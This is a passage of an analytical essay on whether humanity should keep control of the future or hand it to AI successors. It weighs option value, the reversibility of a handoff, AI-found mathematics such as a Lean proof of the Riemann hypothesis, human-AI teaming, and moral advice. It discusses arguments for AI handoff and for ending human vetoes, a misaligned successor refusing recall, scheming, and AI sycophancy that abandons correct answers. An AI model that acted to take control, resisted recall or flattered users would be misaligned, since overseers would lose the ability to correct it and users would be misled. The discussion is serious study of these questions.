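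A longer critical comment under Barnett's post draws a different conclusion from his low expectations of humanity. The commenter thought that people have more influence if they keep control than if they shape AI systems that will seize power, because people in control could always create AI with the preferences they wanted later. In the commenter's view, someone who shared Barnett's apparent view of how humans and unaligned AI would use resources should instead be "very excited" about a political campaign for humanity to willingly hand most resources to a carefully built successor whose moral views people could agree were broadly reasonable. This seems right, and it fits Greenblatt's advice to think carefully about whom to defer to.

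### Whether the option survives in bad futures

Published critics of option value have mostly written about a different decision, whether to prevent human extinction so that later generations can decide what to do with the future. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should see great option value in preserving humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. MacAskill had added that a humanity that survives can always let itself die out later. Rozendal replies that this option has value only if future people are both able and motivated to change course, and that such people would rarely have let their future become bad enough to need changing.

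Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, make a similar point about settling space. Future people who saw that settlement would do harm could refrain from it, but only if their values, understanding, unselfishness and coordination all passed a threshold that may be quite high. They might have to resist strong economic pressure and stop every group that wanted to leave. People who passed that threshold would probably settle space fairly decently anyway. In their model, the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option not to settle is worth 0.07. If those values follow a bell curve centred on zero, a perfect ability to avoid every bad future would be worth about 0.22, so the option has only about a third of its possible value.

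The same criticism applies to waiting before succession, because H and r probably rise and fall together. Humans who would use AI badly are also likely to ignore good evidence that they should hand over. For example, if humans are equally likely to turn out wise or foolish, H might be 80 and r 90% if they are wise, and H 20 and r 10% if they are foolish. Waiting would then be worth 89 with wise humans and 24 with foolish ones, an average of 56.5, which is worse than handing over at once. Using the average H of 50 and the average r of 50% would instead give 62.5, making waiting look slightly better than handing over at once. That figure is too high because the humans most likely to switch have the least to gain from it.

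This result depends partly on the example's assumption that wise and foolish humans would have equally good successors. People too foolish to use AI well would probably also build a worse successor, so they would lose less by keeping control than in the example.

The critics also don't favour succession in general. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect indifferent or malicious agents to be responsible for most of the harm in the future, and their example of such agents is misaligned AI. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Lukas Gloor at length. He calls the naive version of the argument mistaken because most bad futures come from things going wrong by accident before anyone has finished reflecting. But he thinks a more careful version still adds quite a bit to the case for preventing extinction, partly because later generations will know more.

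A commenter on the same essay has a more basic worry. The argument works best for someone keeping their own options open, but humanity as a whole might often choose the exact opposite of what this commenter would. The commenter jokes that nobody else would be reassured if AI systems bent on making paperclips first reflected at length on whether the clips should be green or blue. The joke applies to reflection in general, and a successionist could make it about humans.

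### Whether either transfer could be undone

The argument so far assumes that people could reverse a decision to keep control, but not a decision to hand it to AI. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) disputes this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Because humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, Bentham's Bulldog sees no obvious reason why leaving power with humans, who might later pass it to AI, is less risky than giving it to AI, which might later pass it back. An early handoff should ideally include a legal process, something like a constitutional convention, through which humans could take back control. Developers should also train AI to be wary of fixing any values permanently, a caution that current models seem to show more than most people do.

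In the numerical example, suppose humans hand over at once and, if the successor proves bad, regain power with probability k. With H at 70, handing over at once is worth 60 + 25k and waiting is worth 70 + 15r. If k and r are both 1, each plan is worth 85 and the order makes no difference, so Bentham's Bulldog is right that the two are symmetrical in principle. If r is 0.5, handing over at once is better only if k is above 0.7.

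But k is the chance that a *bad* successor gives power back. A successor that made an honest mistake, perhaps by filling galaxies with minds that turned out not to be conscious, might well agree to do so. One that cared only about its own aims would have good reason to refuse, and as a superintelligence it would probably be able to. Humans would also have to notice the problem and remember how to run a civilisation after leaving it to AI for a long time. This is Rozendal's objection again, and it is more damaging here than it was for human control, because foolish voters may change their minds and their children may disagree with them. A human tyrant with loyal AI is the exception, since he could block a later choice about as effectively as a bad successor could.

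A legal right of recall also conflicts somewhat with the kind of handoff Bentham's Bulldog finds most promising, in which humans give AI systems political rights. Digital minds could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. A constitutional convention in which everybody voted would then have an AI majority. Letting only humans vote would disenfranchise the digital minds, who would be most of the population, and Bentham's Bulldog considers this one of the worst dangers of continued human control. The right of recall might therefore last only as long as digital minds had few votes or were few in number. And if humans judge as badly as the case for handoff supposes, they might recall a good successor.

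A right of recall that reliably worked would leave humans with the final say. The arrangement would then be an extreme form of delegation within AI-empowered humanity, much closer to what Christiano wanted than the word "handoff" suggests. Bentham's Bulldog would also wait for more information before any full handoff. Humans should first have strong evidence that the AI systems aren't scheming and see them make good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company. Then, for a period, humans should make most of the important decisions in consultation with AI. The remaining dispute is over when, if ever, humans should give up the power to take back control.

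Waiting can make a later handoff less likely. Bentham's Bulldog is somewhat worried that measures people might take soon to prevent handoff would lower the odds that it ever happens. A rule that kept AI out of senior government posts for ten years might last for centuries if the officials liked their jobs, and r would fall all that time. Distance could also make a handoff less likely. Anthony DiGiovanni, another writer quoted in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, warns that if people settle space before they have reflected together for long enough, the new civilisations may be too far apart to coordinate on any moral priority.

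So humans who want the option of choosing succession later have to preserve it. They might put off settling distant stars, and they would have to avoid building AI that refused on principle ever to let anyone else take charge. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its AI to have, says that humanity need not get everything about the transition to powerful AI right but does need to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". A permanent human tyranny would be such a mistake, as would a bad successor.

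Shiller's slow replacement would be among the easiest kinds of succession to stop, at least near the beginning. If people had artificial children and disliked the results, they could go back to having babies, as long as enough of them were still young enough. Stopping would become harder with each generation, because the artificial children would grow up and want a say too.

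## Knowledge: whether humans with AI would discover as much as AI alone

Sutton and Faggella expect artificial minds to learn far more than humans could. That is almost certainly true of humans without AI, but whether AI alone would do better than humans with the same AI depends partly on what makes knowledge valuable. Someone might care about finding truths, about some mind understanding them, or about putting them to use. An AI can find a proof that nobody understands, and an engineer can rely on a theorem without following its proof. So human direction might reduce one of these without reducing the others.

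### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) govern how irregularly the prime numbers occur. According to the hypothesis, every zero lies on a single line, apart from an orderly set that mathematicians have long understood.

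Earlier in the year, another staff member had simply asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic reported that Claude had made progress on a related problem, raising the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

Alpöge contributed much more than a challenge. As a student, he had secretly planned to work on the problem decades later and had tried to learn every tool that might help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge says he was combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "began to leave me in awe".

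The proof is based on Stepanov's argument for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. That argument uses multiplicity, which is roughly how many times over a function equals zero at the same point. Differentiating a polynomial reveals its multiplicity, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating multiplicity. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum of length X, so a sum of length one million would need a thousand. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. By this stage Claude was working in areas Alpöge had not mastered, and he admitted that he was partly paraphrasing its summaries.

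The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, because it needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He is probably right about this proof, given how the earlier challenge went. But successionists are talking about the long run, when human guidance may stop helping. If it does, people can stop giving it and still receive the results. Human direction reduces discovery only if people insist on guiding the AI after their guidance has stopped helping, or if they want it to do something other than make discoveries.

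### Accepting a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Experts usually need months to check a major new proof (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), but Lean's users checked this one in a day.

They could be so quick because a person needs to read only the statement of the theorem, which is a few lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they confirmed. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not a subtly different one. Several proof checkers, written in different programming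 languages, also accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which an independent checker found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations. Like Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The checkers are ordinary programs that give the same result whoever runs them, so the checks do not rely on the AI's judgment of its own work. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the test.

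So, at least in mathematics, humans can accept what AI finds without reading all of it. Most other knowledge is harder to check. No program can certify that a new drug is safe by going through a claim about it line by line.

Accepting a theorem is also different from understanding it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge published no readable paper. He first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then said that this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the real figure was 60,000.

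De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. They think proof is special because people can in principle check it themselves instead of taking someone's word for it. They are right that 17 million lines of code give nobody much insight. Their point about trust seems weaker, since anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checkers. Even then, that person would still have to trust the hardware and the people who designed the checks.

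People began to understand the proof better within days. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein had already used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, though it is unfinished and rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Human experts have got further with another AI proof from the autumn, that of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had worked through that proof by mid-October.

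If Claude understands its own proof in any sense, it does so whether or not humans are in charge. Under human direction, people also gain understanding when they ask for explanations. An AI civilisation might never write those explanations, because it would have nobody to write them for.

People can already use the result. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only by assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved that form too, so the answers are now guaranteed, and people can rely on them without understanding the proof.

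### Results from a single prompt

Humans had a much smaller part in the mathematics that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents results from an unreleased model, along with Lean versions of proofs. The model worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, or about one family for every eleven problems. Most results came from one prompt to one AI agent, and most used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

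People still chose the problems and decided what to publish, but these results mostly didn't need anyone like Alpöge. A successionist could fairly say that AI made the discoveries alone once it had a list of questions. This is good evidence that discovery may soon need very little from humans, but not that humans get in the way, because they contributed almost nothing and received all the results. Alpöge also built on the release. The timeline in his letter begins with a result OpenAI announced that day and ends with his own proof less than six weeks later.

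Humans could still slow down what happens after discovery. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI speeds up the first two far more than the last two. Tao therefore expects proofs to pile up faster than people can referee or absorb them.

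His remedy would hold back some results. He suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and he would consider a proof incomplete if no human could explain it, even if a computer had verified it. Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it, so under that rule he would have had to wait, and other mathematicians would have started simplifying it later. In this case, human direction would have reduced the knowledge available to everyone, at least for a while.

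One practical reason Tao cares about the slow stages is that many applications become feasible only once mathematicians have fully digested the underlying theory. AI has benefited from that work too, because it trained on theories that people spent centuries refining. A large stock of undigested proofs may therefore be less useful than it seems, to AI as well as to humans. An AI that learned from its own experience, as Sutton expects, might digest proofs itself. But it could do that while working for humans, who could relax Tao's rule if the AI's explanations proved reliable.

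### Why a team can do worse than its AI

Human direction could reduce discovery if AI came to do better alone than with people, as it already has in chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a match of "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of humans and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at managing their machines. But chess programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a person who overruled the best of them was far more likely to spoil its play than to improve it. Some people worry that humans would likewise do more harm than good by overruling AI on moral questions.

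Experiments outside chess found a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI beat people without it by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It mattered a great deal who was better to begin with:

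| Who did better alone | Combination compared with the better one alone |
|---|---|
| Humans | 0.46 standard deviations better |
| AI | 0.54 standard deviations worse |

The losses came mainly from tasks in which people made decisions. When people created something, such as a text, the average effect was slightly positive, but too uncertain to rule out zero. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they provide little evidence about how well people work with today's systems. If AI is now better than people at more tasks, the second row of the table applies more often than it did.

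A team can also fail because information gets lost between its members. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some could consult a language model, while a control group used whatever they normally would. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Users left out important details and didn't always accept correct suggestions. The models were from 2024, and newer ones might ask better questions.

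Overruling causes a different problem, which simple algebra makes clear. Suppose an AI is right with probability a. A person reviews its answers, correcting a wrong one with probability c and spoiling a right one with probability w. Then:

Accuracy of the team = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

A reviewer raises an AI's accuracy, a, only if c/w is greater than a/(1 − a), where c is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects and w is the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 1.5 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer. At 90% the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely, and at 99% more than 99 times. The same reviewer can therefore help a less accurate AI and harm a more accurate one. For example, a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 10% of right answers would raise an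 AI's accuracy from 60% to 70%, but would lower it from 90% to 85%.

Letting AI work alone on goals that humans choose avoids much of this, because nobody interferes with the work. Tao describes a 2026 test called First Proof, in which mathematicians supplied ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. Four AI systems attempted them, and experts refereed the answers. Seven problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. The test had no human-AI teams, so it can't show whether a human partner would have helped or hurt, but it does show that people can set the goals, leave the work to AI and still get good research.

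People could set poor goals, perhaps by chasing famous problems and neglecting important ones. They could instead ask the AI which problems look most promising and keep only a veto, though using it would sometimes prevent discoveries. But choosing what to study depends partly on what people want to know, so an AI that is better at proofs is not necessarily better at choosing problems. A person with information the AI lacks will still have to pass it on, with the losses that Bean and colleagues found.

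### Where research slows down

Mathematics needs little apart from thinking, but most sciences also need experiments, which AI has not sped up as much. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

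These are scientists' own estimates, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Some of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI. Still, we would expect a growing backlog if AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them.

An AI civilisation would have this problem too. Cells take time to divide, a drug's long-term effects take years to study, and light takes time to reach a telescope. AI could build more laboratories and choose better experiments, but it could also do this under human direction. Even without humans, AI would have to check its own results. Tao warns that generative AI optimises for answers that look right, which makes it prone to scoring well on a test without having the quality the test is meant to detect.

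An AI civilisation would avoid waiting for human committees, referees and regulators. An invented project shows how much that might matter. Suppose that it would take unaided humans ten years, and that AI cuts the time needed for thinking to almost nothing:

| Years spent on | Unaided humanity | AI-empowered humanity | AI civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Experiments | 4 | 4 | 4 |
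| Approval and checking | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 4.5 |

The AI civilisation finishes 5.5 years sooner than unaided humans, but 4 of those years come from having AI and only 1.5 from removing the humans. If every project went like this, humans with AI would take 1,000 years to learn what the AI civilisation would learn in 750. That is a real loss, though people could reduce it by automating the approval of harmless research. Some of the delay is also useful, since a good successor would presumably still want an ethics review before experimenting on beings that could suffer.

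Humans with AI might lose more discoveries by wanting things other than knowledge. Rich countries spend roughly 3% of national income on research and development, and an AI that valued knowledge above everything might spend most of what it had. More spending usually brings diminishing returns, though. If each doubling of spending yields the same number of extra discoveries, spending ten times as much yields only about 3.3 times as many extra discoveries as spending twice as much. Someone who thinks knowledge matters most still has a reason to prefer a successor devoted to it. But that successor would have to value knowledge for its own sake, and Alexander's example of the paperclip-making AI suggests that a successor might study physics only as long as physics was useful.

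### Knowledge that humans cannot grasp

A successionist could concede that AI would discover nearly as much under human direction, but object that a deep truth is valuable only when a mind grasps it. If unenhanced humans can never grasp the deepest truths, a world with humans in charge might accumulate proofs that the people who own them can't understand.

Tao quotes William Thurston's 1994 view that mathematics should be judged by whether it helps people "understand and think more clearly". De Toffoli and Duede also want proofs to give humans insight. A successionist can agree that insight matters but ask why the insight has to be human.

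Even if knowledge can be valuable without any human understanding it, this supports succession less than it seems to, because AI-empowered humanity would include the AI that made the discoveries. If that AI can grasp them in whatever way makes knowledge valuable, it can do so while humans decide how the future goes. Humans could also create digital minds whose main pleasure was mathematics, and let them pursue it. Greenblatt's ideal future, in which humans stay in control but most inhabitants are not human, has plenty of room for such minds.

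Suppose instead that grasping a truth requires consciousness and AI has none. Then an AI civilisation would make discoveries that nobody in it grasped. Humans could follow at least some of the explanations, and only they would have the kind of knowledge the successionist values, so the successionist's own principle would favour keeping them.

Humans could narrow the gap further by enhancing themselves. Someone who had extended their memory, or uploaded their mind to faster hardware, might follow a 60,000-page argument as easily as a mathematician now follows a short paper. People might not want to change that much, and there may be truths that only a mind very different from a human one could understand. Another mind could still understand those truths, but humans would have to be content with knowing that it understood them.

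The successionist could reply that whoever makes the decisions should understand the knowledge behind them, because humans who rely on AI for conclusions they can't follow may approve bad plans or reject good ones. This is the best version of the objection because it concerns how people use knowledge, so having an AI that understands doesn't answer it. But decision-makers often don't need to know why something is true. A patient choosing between two operations needs to know the likely results and the risks, not the biochemistry, provided the surgeon is honest and the patient has some way to detect dishonesty.

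## Moral reflection: whether humans would reach and follow better values

For AI advice to improve humanity's choices, AI has to produce good moral arguments, and people have to recognise them as good, care about the conclusions and act on them. Few successionists doubt that humans with AI would have the arguments, but they question whether humans would be persuaded by them and act accordingly.

Suppose that AI finds the right answer to a moral question 90% of the time, and that people recognise 70% of those answers, come to care about half of the ones they recognise, and act on 60% of the ones they care about. With these invented numbers, humans with AI advice do the right thing about 19% of the time. An AI acting on its own answers would do so 90% of the time, but only if it always recognised, cared about and acted on the right answers it found. Its makers would have to have taught it to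 tell good arguments from merely clever ones and to care about their conclusions, and they could fail at either.

### The case for handing over

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, makes the fullest case against human direction in the June 2026 essay that also disputed whether waiting is safer than handing over first. He uses the right baseline, humans who consult a superintelligence, and argues that they would still do worse than AI successors.

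He expects AI to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Developers can aim directly for goodness, which evolution did not select for in humans, and he sees no obvious limit to how compassionate or scrupulous they could make an AI. He thinks current models are already nicer and more reflective than people. If Claude were coherent enough to be president, he suspects he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. Greater intelligence would help with hard practical problems, such as dividing resources in space without wasting them on competition. And when technology changes quickly, some threats may require a faster response than any human could give.

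Bentham's Bulldog argues that keeping humans in charge, with AI as their adviser, would be like letting a complete amateur veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. The veto would not improve Carlsen's play. If AI judges better than people do, it will usually be right when the two disagree.

He also predicts that people would ignore the advice that matters most. Almost every creature that can feel is a wild animal, yet most people have never thought about whether the suffering of wild animals matters. If a superintelligence told them that it mattered a great deal, he thinks most wouldn't care much, and he expects the same response to advice about digital minds. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they ought to give away most of their money, rarely change how they live. People readily make the moral changes they don't mind making, so the advice they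 haven't yet followed will be the advice they most dislike. He thinks past societies with AI advisers would have corrected some of their worst errors but kept a number of catastrophic ones.

The stakes, in his view, are enormous. He compares three kinds of world, and his guesses about their value come out as follows if the best is worth 100:

| World | How people or AI use its resources | Value |
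|---|---|---|
| Optimal | According to the right values | 100 |
| Compromise | According to a bargain among reasonable moral views | Below 10 |
| Unguided | According to no particular moral view, much as now | Below 1 |

He expects a well-run handoff to produce the optimal world if there are moral facts, and the compromise world if there aren't. In the compromise world, AI would act as though it answered to a parliament representing the views people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of humanity would end up as total utilitarians, for example, total utilitarianism would get half the seats. He expects continued human control to produce the unguided world, which he estimates has less than 10% of the value of the compromise world.

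Before AI takes most decisions, Bentham's Bulldog wants evidence of alignment, low-stakes trials and a period of joint decisions with humans. He also wants the AI to have stable preferences, be willing to keep revising its values, be vastly more intelligent than humans, and be good at philosophy. People might test its philosophical ability partly by asking professional philosophers whether it surpasses the best of them. He is therefore not proposing to hand over to today's AI, and his disagreement with human direction is mainly about what should follow the period of joint decisions.

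### How long a veto is worth having

The chess comparison works because everyone knows that Carlsen is better than the amateur and is trying to win. People meeting a new superintelligence would be unsure of both its skill and its aims, and a veto protects them mainly against being wrong about either.

Suppose that a trustworthy AI's plan would make the world better by 100 points, that an untrustworthy AI's plan would make it worse by 400, and that blocking a plan leaves things as they are. Human reviewers wrongly block 30% of good plans and catch only 60% of bad ones. If q is the probability that the AI is trustworthy, then:

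Value without a veto = 100q − 400(1 − q)

Value with a veto = 70q − 160(1 − q)

The veto is worth having until q reaches 8/9, or about 89%. If a bad plan would lose 4,000 points, that threshold rises to nearly 99%. So even rather poor judges can be useful until people are quite sure of the AI. After that, their veto does more harm than good, and blocking 30% of the good plans would be terrible if those plans would end some vast atrocity.

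Bentham's Bulldog could accept all of this, because he wants strong evidence before handoff and expects to get it. He says that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. But they might also be alive and not know. An AI with slightly wrong values might run a pleasant civilisation for centuries while filling distant galaxies with minds that felt nothing, and the people in that civilisation would have little reason to suspect it.

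Some readers worried more about whoever owns the AI. One commenter on Forethought's website pointed out that companies and states can rewrite an AI's mind in a way that nobody can rewrite a person's. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AI systems under such control presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so he wouldn't favour handing over to them. The commenter answered that the owners could make an AI virtuous to win it power, then seize control of it. This is a good answer, because testing an AI's character before the handoff protects nobody if someone can still change it afterwards. Bentham's Bulldog's essay does suggest requiring AI systems from several companies to agree on a plan, with investigators checking for collusion. That would make tampering harder, but the commenter doubted it would be hard enough.

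### Telling good moral reasoning from bad

Anyone can test how good a chess program is by playing it, but ethics has no comparable test. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts this and gives maybe a 60% chance that the world could ever build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AI never finds them, he thinks it will probably get closer than humans do.

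One of his proposals relies on the fact that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on their conclusions, and developers would use the grades to improve the systems until they somewhat surpassed their graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. Another proposal, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is to build several superintelligences that reason in different ways, some giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity. People would test them on questions with checkable answers, such as in mathematics and forecasting, and put their moral questions to whichever system did best.

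Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that these could fail. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, and a way of thinking that predicts events accurately may have the wrong starting points for ethics. On Forethought's podcast, his interviewer Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that repeated self-grading would work well enough. Training on grades rewards whatever impresses the graders, which is the danger Tao described in mathematics, and moral philosophers have no equivalent of Lean to catch answers that are impressive but wrong. If the right moral view looks bizarre, as Bentham's Bulldog expects, marking down bizarre answers will train the system to avoid the truth, but welcoming them may reward nonsense.

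People can sometimes recognise a good moral argument that they could never have found. So an objection posted in the comments on Forethought's website, that people would already have to know the right moral answers to check an AI's, goes too far. The objection came from an AI to which a reader had given the handoff essay, and the AI labelled it fatal. Checking is still harder for handoff than for advice. People with an AI adviser can consider its arguments one at a time, accepting what it says about wild animals and rejecting what it says about population size. To hand over, they have to judge its moral skill as a whole, including on questions that nobody has asked yet.

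People might also lose the ability to judge. A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that reviewing someone else's solutions doesn't exercise the ability to produce them, and that people can assess difficult work only because they have done similar work themselves. Reviewers could still sound competent long after they had lost their competence. This counts against any arrangement in which AI does the moral thinking and humans approve it. People could keep in practice by working through some hard decisions without AI, though they might be tempted to stop if the AI was always right.

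### Whether advice changes minds

There is some evidence that people do listen, contrary to what some successionists say. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed in and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, over three rounds. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Many people had thought that evidence couldn't change such believers' minds.

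The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind also described in 2024, deals more directly with values. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question, and the system drafts statements that the whole group might endorse. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts, presents the likely winner and revises it in response to their criticisms. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

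These experiments are encouraging but fairly easy tests. A conspiracy theory is usually a false claim about facts, and someone who gives it up loses little. A group can also agree on a statement because it requires little of its members. Neither experiment tested whether people would accept an unwelcome moral conclusion and make sacrifices to follow it.

Commercial AI systems are also flawed as moral advisers because they flatter people, a tendency usually called *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared the answers of AI models with human verdicts on posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of the cases where humans did not. In two further studies with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed real conflicts from their own lives, a flattering AI left people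 less willing to repair the relationship than an AI that avoided flattery.

People may not notice this, or may like it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews earlier research in which agreeable AI made users' attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to think they were more intelligent and empathetic. Users also rated the flattering answers as better. In other work it reviews, models replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after a user disagreed.

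An experiment on a much wider range of decisions had a more hopeful result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as whether to give money to a stranger, contribute to a public good or support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without help, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

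The ordinary chatbot flattered people, offering 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it. The effect was about the same in moral tasks as in others. The more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker effect, but it did not drive people further apart than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% expected the AI to push people apart.

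Conlon and Schwardmann think even a flattering adviser mentions considerations the user has missed. The chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, which fits this explanation. They also note that the earlier study of personal conflicts compared flattering AI with AI that avoided flattery, so it can't show whether people would have done better without AI.

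People can move closer together without moving closer to the truth, though. If one person means to give a stranger half of the money and another means to give nothing, a conversation that leads both to give a quarter has made one choice better and the other worse, whichever is which. The stakes in these decisions were also low. The experiment is some evidence against the idea that AI advice would harden people in their existing beliefs, but it is little evidence of how they would respond to a demand for real sacrifice on behalf of wild animals.

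Developers can choose to build AI advisers that are better for moral reflection. MacAskill told Wiblin that he would like AI to help people reflect on their values and consider the consequences for others, without promoting a particular moral view. Commercial pressure might discourage developers from building such advisers if people prefer flattery, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyed it less. Perhaps they liked some flattery, but the less sycophantic chatbot already gave them enough.

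### How much of the future would follow reflection

People could agree with every argument and still spend the universe on themselves. The commenter in Neyman's 2024 thread who thought human control would keep two thirds of the future's value was fairly optimistic about this. If humans stay in control, they guessed, more than half of all intergalactic computing resources will serve the conclusions of careful reflection with an altruistic bent. They gave three reasons:

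1. It is fairly natural for humans to reflect and grow smarter.
2. People who don't reflect in this way probably won't care about using vast resources in other galaxies.
3. Very rich people spend a reasonable fraction of their money on altruism, and much of the rest goes on status goods that are unlikely to consume galaxies.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt all three. It belongs to *Better Futures*, an essay series on how good the future could be if humanity survives. In it, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people with superintelligent help would mostly arrive at the right moral view and want to act on it.

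They grant that AI could give everyone far more reflection than any philosopher has had, by running billions of simulations in which a person thinks for millions of years. But people might not want the results. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that endless reflection would convince them to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway. Explaining the conclusions might not help either if people lack the concepts to understand them, as a Sumerian priest would if someone tried to explain online privacy.

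Selfish wants may not run out either. Somebody might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or ever more shrines to their own image, or a larger work of galactic art than a rival has. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. That share is low, but it isn't quite the right test of the commenter's claim, because if a billionaire wants ten houses and will never want a galaxy, other people will decide what happens to the galaxies, however little the billionaire gives to charity.

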